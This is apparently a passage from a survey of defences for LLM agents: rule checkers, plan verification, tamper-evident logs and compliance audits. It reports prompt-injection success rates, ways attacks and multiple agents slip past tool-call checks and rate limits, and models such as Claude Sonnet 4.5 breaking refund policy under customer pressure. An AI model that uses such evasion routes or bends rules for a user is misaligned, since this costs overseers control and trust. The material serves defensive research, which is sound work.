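In tests with GPT-4o, the contracts that did not learn from the attacks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 71.8 percent of tasks with these contracts and 72.6 percent with no defence. Using a language model to remove unneeded tools reduced successful attacks further, to 6.8 percent, and the agent completed the same share of tasks. However, this defence took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for the contracts.

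Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed across all models, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others led it to put the attacker's text in its reply. No check on tool calls can stop these attacks. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values, so the contract had no suspicious target to block.

A replay also can't show what an agent would do after being blocked. Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the task as failed. But a live agent might recover and finish the task, or reach the attacker's goal another way, as may have happened in a few of Ray's reruns.

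### Checking a single call

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the agent must ask the user first (the response). Other responses are to stop the agent, take a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. Most of the published rules depend only on the proposed action and the current situation.

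Researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs programs, and they gave it 750 risky instructions from 25 categories. It refused some of them. In two other categories, it wrote programs that did not contain the requested fault. In the remaining categories, it tried to run 364 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them, or 91 percent. Reviewers decided that 58 of the flagged programs were harmless and let them run.

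The second agent controls a robot arm in a home. With AgentSpec, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, such as fire and electric shock, but it also completed fewer safe tasks (54.3 percent, down from 58.6). One rule prevented 96 hazards by allowing the robot to pour liquids only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. When told to pour a mug of water onto a laptop, the robot could still find the mug, fill it and pick it up, but the rule stopped it from pouring.

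The third agent drives a simulated car. Wang and colleagues took its rules from an earlier project on repairing driving behaviour, and the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. Checking the programming and household agents' rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

### Checking the history

Many customer-service rules depend on what has already happened. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against the earlier calls and the shop's database. For example, the agent must look up the customer's identity before it looks up an order, and that identity must match the order's owner.

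A solver takes the history, adds the proposed call and checks whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem, such as one argument, and regenerate the call from there. Commercial models don't allow enough access for this, so Agent-C requests a new call.

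In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its instructions prohibited it. Agent-C allowed refunds only to the order's original payment method or a gift card, so with it the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs in which the agent followed all the rules, and the second is the share in which it also completed the task.

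| Model and setting | Unguarded | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% / 26% | 84% / 37% | 100% / 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% / 17% | 79% / 39% | 100% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% / 77% | not tested | 100% / 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% / 42% | not tested | 100% / 44% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C increased compliance much more than it increased task completion. The benefit was clearer when customers tried to break the rules. In 17 such shop scenarios, the model broke the rules for the customer 29 percent of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

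AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on completing airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Its low compliance may also partly reflect the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it in this comparison. AgentSpec has no special notation for order in time, but its conditions are ordinary program functions that can receive the agent's earlier steps, so someone could use it to write rules about history.

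Agent-C took longer than the other methods that did not use a second model. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guard. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42 percent of shop tasks when it regenerated only part of a call. When it regenerated the whole call, it completed 37 percent and used about two-thirds more output text. Compliance was 100 percent in both cases.

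The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the database while Agent-C checks a call. If that assumption is false, two agents could break a rule together, as in Sterling's budget example.

### Verifying a plan first

Blocking a call prevents a violation but can leave the agent with no way to finish its task. An airline agent might cancel a booking and only then discover that it can't book the replacement the customer wanted. *Soteria* addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it uses any tools. The plan is a state machine with guards, and a program called Dafny checks three things:

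- Every call in the plan satisfies its precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck before reaching an end state.
- Every route through the plan obeys the rules.

If a check fails, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to eight times.

For example, an airline may require that before cancelling a booking, the agent checks that the customer hasn't taken any of its flights. The agent might first plan to look up the booking, confirm that the customer made it less than 24 hours ago and cancel it. Dafny would reject this plan because it leaves out the check on the flights, and the agent would have to correct it before doing anything.

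Planning also helps enforce requirements that an agent do something later, which a monitor that only halts the agent can't enforce. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can reject any plan that could end successfully without this step. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every call against the history, and the system checks again for unmet requirements at the end of the task.

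The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 207 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that Opus completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Unguarded | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| 114 shop tasks | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| 43 tasks with files, documents and commands | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The last group shows a possible drawback of enforcement. If violations don't count against it, the unguarded agent completed 30 percent of these tasks, compared with 19 percent for Soteria. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the completion rate on this measure also fell from 16 to 9 percent. Some of the lost tasks may have been possible to finish only by breaking a rule, but others may have had a permitted route that the agent failed to find.

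Soteria also cost more in conversations because the agent made a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. The tasks with files needed only one plan each, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

A further test added the parts of the system one at a time, using airline tasks and the model GPT-5.4-mini.

| System | Completed without a violation | Kept all the rules |
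|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% |
| Plan with verification | 46% | 80% |
| Reusable, verified sub-plans added | 50% | 80% |
| Monitor on each call added | 60% | 100% |

Even with verified plans, the agent broke a rule in one run in five, largely because it was free to depart from its plan. The monitor therefore matters a great deal, but this test doesn't show how much the plan adds because no version had the monitor without a plan.

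Soteria followed all the rules in every test, but the same formulas were used to block calls and to score the runs. A perfect score therefore shows that the monitor worked as designed, not that the formulas matched the airline's written rules.

### What a check without memory misses

Some harmful sequences consist entirely of calls that would be acceptable on their own. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) tested one such sequence, made up of 500 identical money transfers. The protocol gives each request a risk score. It approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score higher. Each transfer scores 35, so a check that evaluates each request separately approves all 500.

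With a memory of earlier requests, the protocol behaved differently:

1. It approved the first two transfers.
2. From the third, it added 15 points for repetition. The score rose to 50, and eight transfers went to a person.
3. From the eleventh, it added another 20 points for the high rate of requests. The score reached 70, and the protocol denied three transfers.
4. After three denials, it blocked the agent for a time, which stopped the remaining 487 requests.

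The version without memory used the same scoring code but got zero whenever it looked up earlier requests, so it was certain to fail. The requests were synthetic, and no language model was involved. The test illustrates why memory is necessary, but it doesn't measure how often real agents produce such sequences. It also doesn't establish that blocking was the right response, since a payroll agent might have good reason to make 500 transfers in a row.

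Remembering past requests can also cause mistakes. In another of Fernandez's tests, an agent read public data 11 times and then requested a transfer from a sensitive account. On its own, the transfer scored 50 and would have gone to a person. Because the protocol counted all the agent's requests together, the harmless reads raised the score to 70 and the protocol denied the transfer. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource, which brought the score back to 50.

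With the fix, agents can more easily avoid the limit by spreading out their requests. An agent that made two transfers from each of 50 accounts could make 100 transfers without any review. Several agents can also avoid the limit by dividing the transfers from one account among themselves. When Fernandez ran five agents together, each got two transfers approved, for a total of ten.

Designers can add memory of earlier requests without a new protocol. Fernandez also tested Open Policy Agent, an existing program that checks requests against written rules. By itself, it approved ten repeated transfers, but when another program supplied a count of earlier requests, it denied transfers above the limit. The system must update the count and make the decision in one step, or it could approve two simultaneous requests when the limit allows only one.

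### Letting a state machine choose the steps

The experiments so far used specifications to limit what agents can do. *SHERPA* structures the workflow as a state machine, with nested states that follow how a human expert would approach the task. If only one transition is possible, the system takes it without calling the language model. Otherwise, either a fixed rule or the model selects the transition.

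One example is a question about how many metal objects a scene contains, not counting spheres. A model that answers directly has to interpret the question, find the right objects and count them in one step, and it often gets the number wrong. In SHERPA, the model first identifies this as a counting question and then lists the relevant objects, which ordinary code counts.

The researchers compared different state machines with methods that didn't use one on three tasks: writing code, naming classes in software designs and answering questions. They found that well-designed state machines significantly improved the results, especially on complex tasks with established expert methods but little training data. They used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so current models may benefit less from state machines.

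*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar approach to engineering simulations, which can require dozens of dependent operations. The system first agrees on the problem and a plan with an engineer. For each step of the plan, the agent then writes the operations, tests them on a temporary copy of the simulation model and corrects any faults. Only a step that passes its checks changes the main model. Whenever the state changes, the system can also replace the agent's long history with a short summary, so the text that the language model must read doesn't keep growing.

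MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, with another AI agent playing the engineer. This result doesn't show how much the state machine contributed, because the system also had detailed plans, checks on the physics and a structured memory.

Lei and colleagues let the agent reason and call tools as it chooses within each state, but the order of the steps is more rigid. If the agent discovers a mistake in a completed step, it can't go back. It has to write a repair as part of the current step and then recheck everything the repair affects. After a set number of failed attempts, it asks the engineer for help.

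Neither of these results measures how much flexibility an agent loses. The earlier comparison of two ways to enforce a verification rule gives a rough idea. The agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with the phase machine as with a check on the tool call, perhaps partly because the phase machine also limited its tools. Soteria avoids such limits in its normal mode by showing the agent the remaining steps of its plan and letting it take other steps. A stricter mode, intended for high-stakes work, permits only the steps in the plan.

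### Errors in translating written rules

All of these systems depend on translating written rules into a form that a program can check. Language models now do much of this translation, and their mistakes show what reviewers should look for.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent, three sample rules and, for two of the agents, a tenth of the test cases. The rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs. For the driving agent, o1 was given no test cases, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

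The results for the household robot are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, 96 percent of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous (precision), and the rules blocked 71 percent of all dangerous actions (recall). However, a table in the paper gives the share of dangerous cases stopped as 96 percent, which conflicts with the 71 percent recall.

The errors were of several kinds:

- Some rules were too narrow. A rule to protect system files covered the files named in the examples but missed similar ones in the same folder.
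- Others were too broad. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.
- Some lacked a condition. A rule for bad weather limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.
- Some led to a poor response. One rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the rule written by hand had it slow down, follow or overtake.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, did better on a different task, in which Kamath and colleagues had it translate the shop's rules for Agent-C. With the translated rules, Qwen3-8B complied in every run and completed 42 percent of the tasks, the same scores as with rules written by hand. Claude had added some unnecessary checks. The test covered only one setting with ordinary customers, who give the agent less reason to break a rule than customers trying to cheat, so a missing rule could have gone unnoticed.

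People also miss errors when they review a model's translation. For Soteria, a language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers then checked the written rules clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formula. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. When they later examined the agents' runs, they still had to fix some incorrect formulas and add some missing ones.

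Xiao and colleagues have software translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. This can reveal a wrong condition, but it can't show a rule that nobody wrote. Recorded violations can expose such gaps, as they did when the SOPBench contracts missed a quarter of the unsafe runs. Designers also need examples of permitted work, because the ban on pouring would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only hazards.

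## Experiments on deciding compliance from the record

When a harness checks a refund, it can query the shop's live database. A reviewer who checks the same refund months later has only the stored entries, which may lack a fact that the harness had. Researchers have studied this problem by writing proofs, deliberately making logging systems fail, and applying rules to thousands of recorded agent runs.

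### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to give. A full verdict covers what was done, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part depends on a different condition, and a record can fail one while meeting the others.

| Condition | What the auditor needs to know | A refund record that fails it |
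|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | what the agent did | lists a call to issue_refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | in what circumstances | shows the payment but not the blocked attempt before it |
| Policy checkability | whether the action complied | omits the manager's reply |
| Responsibility attribution | who caused it | names the agent that paid but not the agent that told it to |
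| Evidence integrity | whether anyone has altered the record | sits in a table that any administrator can edit |

Nian and colleagues also propose measures for each condition. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and another is the share of necessary details the record keeps for those actions. A log that lists every refund without its amount scores 100 percent on the first measure but badly on the second. Coverage of phases also needs two measures, because a record that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. They leave the passing scores to whoever deploys the agent and give no guidance on setting them. They have not yet audited a complete system against all five conditions.

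### A refund trace without its approval

The earlier $180 refund on order 5521 would leave a trace like this:

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify_order, order 5521 | the customer owns the order |
| 2 | issue_refund, order 5521, $180 | blocked: above $100 without approval |
| 3 | request_approval, order 5521, $180 | a manager approves $180 |
| 4 | issue_refund, order 5521, $180 | paid |
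| 5 | close_case | closed |

With all five entries, a reviewer can confirm that the agent complied. Without entry 3, the reviewer can't tell whether the manager approved the refund and the shop lost the entry, or no manager approved anything and a fault in the harness let the second attempt through. The fact that the harness blocked entry 2 and allowed entry 4 shows that it received an approval only if it worked correctly, which is one of the things the audit is meant to check.

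Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields a rule needs and *R* the set of fields the record supplies about the relevant steps. A reviewer can decide the rule only if

*F* ⊆ *R*

If one required field is missing throughout the log, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many events the log contains. The proof is short because the definition of a decidable rule already includes this condition.

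Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an argument that does not depend on that definition. Both histories of order 5521 have the same record, so a method that uses only the record must return the same verdict for both. "Complied" would be wrong for one history and "violated" for the other, so a method that never returns a false verdict must return "undecidable". Zhao's test also handles small refunds better. For a session with only a $40 refund and no approval on file, the proposition, read literally, makes the refund rule undecidable because one of the rule's fields is missing. Under Zhao's test the agent complied, because a $40 refund needs no approval in any history that fits the record.

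An automatic monitor can get this wrong. The temporal formula given earlier flags any refund above $100 that has no matching approval in the log. If the shop checks the trace without entry 3 against this formula, the monitor reports a violation because it treats events missing from the log as if they never happened.

Zhao counts a missing approval as a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, and an authorisation server logs the approvals. The log has no approval for two of the emails. For the first email, the log is complete, so the agent broke the rule, even though its own chat window recorded a confirmation from the user. For the second, the firm lost an hour of the log while moving its storage, so the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao would report the lost log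 as a separate record-keeping failure.

Claims about many actions are easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved large refund disproves the claim that a manager approved every large refund in March. To support the claim, the shop needs an approval for each large refund and evidence that its list of refunds is complete. The agent's own log can't provide that evidence, because it would look the same if the agent had made another refund without logging it. A statement from the payment service could provide it if every refund goes through that service.

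### Protecting a log from changes

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. An *append-only* log accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones. A *hash-chained* log also links the entries mathematically, and a *signed* log lets outsiders check who vouched for them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In the system tested by Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, the hash of entry *eᵢ* is

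*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the previous hash and the new entry end to end. If somebody changes the amount in entry 4 of the refund trace from $180 to $80, the hash of entry 4 no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 5, whose hash was calculated from the old one. Deleting entry 3 also breaks the chain, so the reviewer can tell that somebody removed something, but not what it was.

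Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash from there on. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, therefore lets operators store a copy of the newest hash where nobody can overwrite it. A rewritten chain would end in a hash that does not match the copy. The system can also erase customers' data without breaking the chain, because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the data rather than the data itself.

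A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without trusting the system that stores them. But a signature added today can't show that nobody altered the log yesterday. None of these methods can reveal an event that the harness never logged. If the harness had failed to write entry 3, the other four entries would still form a valid chain.

A chain can also lose its newest entries and still pass every check. Shaw tested how often this happens in a program that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. The program saves each decision in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't save. In 70 runs, most with a deliberate fault such as a database crash, a cut network or a full disk, Shaw compared 155,946 requests with the log and found every decision that a client had received. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before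 writing it to disk. In five runs with a crash, seven decisions that clients had received disappeared from the log, and every chain still passed its checks.

The log in the main test also held 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline and 287 that never arrived. A client that refuses to act without a timely answer would not have run those calls, so an "allow" entry does not prove that a payment went out. The shop would need another entry to record the result.

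Keeping a second log outside the harness helps detect omissions and false entries. Zhao describes a test by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

### The cost of recording each call

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program some of them helped build. Aegis checks tool calls and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay. The measurement covers extracting the call's contents, a network round trip, classification and the policy check. Nian and colleagues do not list the wait for a record to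 reach the disk, the step that prevented losses in Shaw's test.

In Shaw's system, saving the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision when the load was low. Each entry needs the hash of the previous entry, so the program has to add a customer organisation's entries one at a time. On the laptop Shaw used, one organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became long. That rate would be plenty for the refund agent but might limit a company that runs thousands of agents on one chain.

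### Five general rules on stored runs

If a record contains what a rule needs, a monitor can judge runs that finished long ago. Kekatos and colleagues, whose timed rules appeared earlier, tested this on published runs from AgentDojo, the earlier benchmark of planted instructions. The runs include a label that shows whether each attack succeeded. The researchers wanted rules that would work for any agent, so they wrote five that each require approval before a type of risky action:

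- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data to someone else
- operating a device or changing its settings

The monitor recognised the risky actions and the approvals by keywords in tool names. The table shows its results for runs by GPT-4o with no other defence.

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
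| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The totals come from 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 38 percent. Even 22 percent is too high for a system that blocks calls, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for choosing runs for a person to review. The alarms often came early enough to be useful. In 52.4 percent of successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 percent it fired at that call.

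The false alarms occurred because none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs recorded an approval. The condition "unless somebody approved it earlier" therefore never made a difference, and the five rules flagged every action of a risky type, as a list of forbidden keywords would have done. Banking did worst because its legitimate tasks also involve moving money.

Better logging could not have supplied these approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a proposed action. The harmless runs technically broke the rules, which had no way to treat the user's original request as permission. But a second approval may be unnecessary when the user has just asked the agent to pay a bill.

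Recognising actions by keyword also caused errors. The researchers first included "ack", short for "acknowledge", among the words that indicate approval. Those letters also occur in "Slack", so the monitor treated invite_user_to_slack as an approval and ignored every risky action after it. Fixing this and a similar error raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 percent. The team also labelled 54 tools by hand. Using these labels where available raised detection to 79.9 percent, but raised false alarms to 43.9 percent. Recognising actions more accurately therefore didn't solve the main problem, which was that the rules didn't distinguish a legitimate payment from a theft.

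The same five rules flagged 71.8 percent of 483 attacks in another collection, STAC, in which each attack is a chain of calls that look harmless individually. STAC contains no harmless runs, so this result does not measure false alarms.

### Checking the payee's history

Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the general rule about money with one specific to banking, which flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent has already read. They illustrate it with two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, using the same three calls. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the second, the payee's account number appears only in an attacker's email. The new rule allows the first transfer and flags the second.

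This change lowered the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. These figures are for one rule, whereas the banking row above combines all five. The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs from many models. It could not have added any, because it fires only where the general rule does.

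A similar rule for email, which flags recipients not in the user's contacts or calendar, helped less. False alarms fell from 15.2 to 10.9 percent, and detections fell from 42.5 to 39.2 percent. Both rules still flag legitimate payments or messages to new recipients, so a shop would want to have a person review those cases. History drawn from untrusted text can also mislead a monitor.

### Approvals in τ-bench and a twelve-field record

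To see whether approvals are always this rare, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the benchmark of shop and airline tasks that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. τ-bench's written policies require agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data. Customers sent about seven messages per run, compared with one in AgentDojo. In 52.5 percent of runs, the customer explicitly gave permission before a change. In STAC, where users also send several messages, they gave permission before the harmful step in only 0.6 percent of runs.

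Even τ-bench has no tool that records an approval, so the researchers had to search the customers' messages for suitable phrases. About 89 percent of the runs included a change to data, and in many of these the agent may have acted without permission, or the customer may have given it in words the search missed. τ-bench also has no labelled attacks, so it can't show whether the rules would detect more attacks or raise fewer false alarms when approvals are available. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

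They also propose recording twelve fields for each event. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

| Fields | For the $180 refund |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | when the payment took place and in which session |
| actor, tool, action | the agent used issue_refund to make a payment |
| object, recipient | order 5521 and the customer's card |
| source, trust_domain | where the details came from and whether the shop trusts that source |
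| approval_id | which approval covers the payment |
| state_before, state_after | Approved, then Paid |

The harness already has these facts when it runs a tool, so storing them takes little extra work. The list has no separate field for an amount, so the shop would have to add one or store the amount in another field. Otherwise, it could not decide from the record whether a refund followed its rule. Kekatos and colleagues also point out that an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

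The actor field, which records who took each action, can prevent false alarms. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether a model can check compliance from a shortened record, called a ledger, instead of the full log. In some of its tasks, customers of a phone company can use tools themselves. The ledgers often included a customer's action without identifying who took it, and this caused most of their false alarms under a rule about roaming. A model that read the full logs raised none of those false alarms.

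In tasks where an agent operates a computer, ledgers also left out evidence found in file contents and command outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model that read full logs scored 0.896 at separating violations from compliant runs, while models that read two kinds of ledger scored 0.743 and 0.770. Adding the actions that changed something raised the score for the first kind to 0.855, but the ledger was then no longer much shorter than the log.

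### Successful runs that break procedure

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scores an agent by the final contents of the database. An agent can therefore pass by reaching the right result in a forbidden way. Xiao and colleagues used their ContrAgent contracts to look for such cases in 4,464 recorded runs by four models released in 2025. They wrote 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents.

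Each model had attempted every task four times. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of tasks in which all four attempts reached the right result, and the second is the percentage in which all four also followed the 37 rules.

| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
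| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

Claude's zeros come mainly from one formatting rule. All three policies forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude did this in 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs. When Xiao and colleagues excluded that rule, Claude's second figures rose to 59 percent in the shop, 26 percent for the airline and 19 percent for the phone company. The shop figure is higher than any other model could have scored under any set of rules, because none of them reached the right result in more than 52.6 percent of tasks.

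A single compliance score can therefore mislead unless it separates rules by how much they matter. Some of the other violations could affect customers more. In 46 percent of its successful runs for the phone company, o4-mini took some action before looking up the customer's data usage, although the policy required the lookup first.

The true number of violations may be higher, because Xiao and colleagues included only rules they could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, which the traces don't contain.

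### Harm that depends on what people write

R-Judge contains 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to it and flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. They concluded that most of the unsafe records, such as those with privacy leaks or bad advice, can't be recognised from the sequence of actions.

Xiao and colleagues did far better on the same collection. Their contracts flagged 87 percent of the unsafe records, and 97 percent of the records they flagged were unsafe. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8 percent, compared with about 89 percent for people and 74.4 percent for GPT-4o. One other system, which used a language model that could look up similar past cases, did better still.

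Two differences probably explain much of the gap. ContrAgent can search for patterns in what users and models write, while the five general rules depend on tool names. Xiao and colleagues also based their contracts on R-Judge's own list of risks, so the contracts may do worse on risks the list doesn't mention. Together, the results suggest that many harmful records contain recognisable patterns, but that a designer has to know roughly what to look for.

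### A correct refusal that left no record

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, tested whether a state machine leads to better records when an AI system recommends changes to a company's network security. Their program has three states, Monitor, Alert and Enforce. Before changing state, it checks who is asking for the change, what evidence supports it and whether the specification permits it. After the change, it checks that the firewalls have adopted it and tries to restore the previous state if they haven't.

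The baseline was a set of scripts that imitated cautious, hasty and ordinary human operators. Both methods handled the same 36 scenarios, which used simulated firewalls, and fixed recommendations replaced a live AI model. Agbedo and Qu gave each method a control score from 0 to 1, the average of four component scores.

| Part of the score | Scripts | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer trace the change of state? | 0.472 | 0.972 |
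| Does the record name the actor and the evidence? | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Does the record contain all seven standard fields? | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Did any necessary reversal finish within a minute? | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Control score | 0.720 | 0.972 |

The state machine scored higher in 26 scenarios, tied in nine and scored lower in one, where someone who had not proved their identity tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. The state machine correctly refused but wrote no log entry, so it got zero for the first three parts. It got full marks for the fourth because there was nothing to reverse, which gave it an overall score of 0.25. A security team reading the log later would not know about the attempt. Recording refusals as well as changes, as the refund harness does in entry 2, would fix this.

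The state machine's other failure showed that requiring a quick reversal doesn't ensure that the system can carry it out in time. The researchers had deliberately slowed a firewall connection, and restoring the previous state took about 121 seconds, twice the limit. The scripts took 144 seconds.

Differences in scoring weaken the comparison. The traceability test was stricter for the state machine, whose last entry had to contain the correct starting state and whose log had to pass an integrity check, while the scripts needed only one entry that named both states. For the seven standard fields, Agbedo and Qu scored only the state machine's last entry but averaged all of the scripts' entries, so an incomplete early entry could lower only the scripts' score. They later removed the integrity check and, separately, applied the scripts' requirement for both states to the state machine, but neither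 change altered any result. They did not make the scoring the same for the other parts of the record.

The size of the advantage also depends on how much each part counts, ranging from 0.056 if only reversals count to 0.5 if only traceability does. The scripts' profiles also affected which details the scripts recorded, and no human operators took part, so the score of 0.720 does not measure how well real security staff keep records.

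## Experiments on recovering state models from behaviour

An audit compares a record with a rule, but many organisations run agents whose rules nobody has written down. These organisations usually have logs, and researchers have built programs that turn them into a state model, which people can read, use to predict failures or compare with a written specification.

### An automaton from three refund traces

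Suppose the shop had never written its refund table and had only three traces:

1. verify_order, issue_refund, close_case (a $40 refund)
2. verify_order, issue_refund, request_approval, issue_refund, close_case (the $180 refund on order 5521, including the blocked first attempt)
3. verify_order, close_case (a customer who changed their mind)

The simplest model lists which action directly follows which.

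| Action | What directly followed it, and how often |
|---|---|
| start of the run | verify_order (3) |
| verify_order | issue_refund (2), close_case (1) |
| issue_refund | close_case (2), request_approval (1) |
| request_approval | issue_refund (1) |
| close_case | nothing |

The tree-merging method of Cho and colleagues, described earlier, gives the same result. The tree for these traces has eight points, including the start. Merging the points that share a last action combines the two issue_refund points into one and the three close_case points into one. This leaves five states, one for the start and one for each action. The table lists their transitions.

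A fourth trace might be verify_order, request_approval, issue_refund, close_case. Here the agent asks for approval before it tries to pay $180, as the shop would prefer, and the refund table permits every step. The automaton still rejects the trace at the second step, because none of the three recorded runs went straight from verifying the order to requesting approval.

The automaton also accepts a run that the refund table forbids, in which an agent refunds $40, gets approval for $180 and then makes another refund. It accepts this run because the second trace also has a refund, a request and another refund in that order. The harness blocked the first refund in that trace, but the merged state doesn't record this. The shop could fix the fault by giving blocked and successful refunds different names before building the model. Somebody has to make such choices for each kind of log, and the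 choices determine which differences the model can represent.

Cho and colleagues also drop any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection of traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. Three traces are too few to illustrate this step. It removes odd detours, but it could also remove the only instance of an agent paying without approval, so an auditor should leave it out.

### Predicting the next step and failure

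Cho and colleagues built automata from 80 percent of the runs in each of their twelve datasets and tested them on the rest. Their main measure was *replay fitness*, the share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow, averaged over traces. It was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

For next-step prediction, GPT-4.1-mini had to name the next action given the beginning of a run. In one version, the prompt also included the automaton's probabilities for the current state and up to 15 common continuations. In another, it included typical sequences from successful runs, taken from an existing method called Agent Workflow Memory. Accuracy was higher with the automaton than with these sequences on all eight datasets in this comparison, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on six.

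The automaton's format affected accuracy. On shop tasks from τ²-bench, the model was right 65.1 percent of the time with a short summary of the automaton and 52.2 percent with a full list of its states and transitions. It scored 52.9 percent with workflow memory and 27.6 percent with neither the automaton nor workflow memory. The researchers chose the short format using this dataset, so the other seven datasets give a fairer test.

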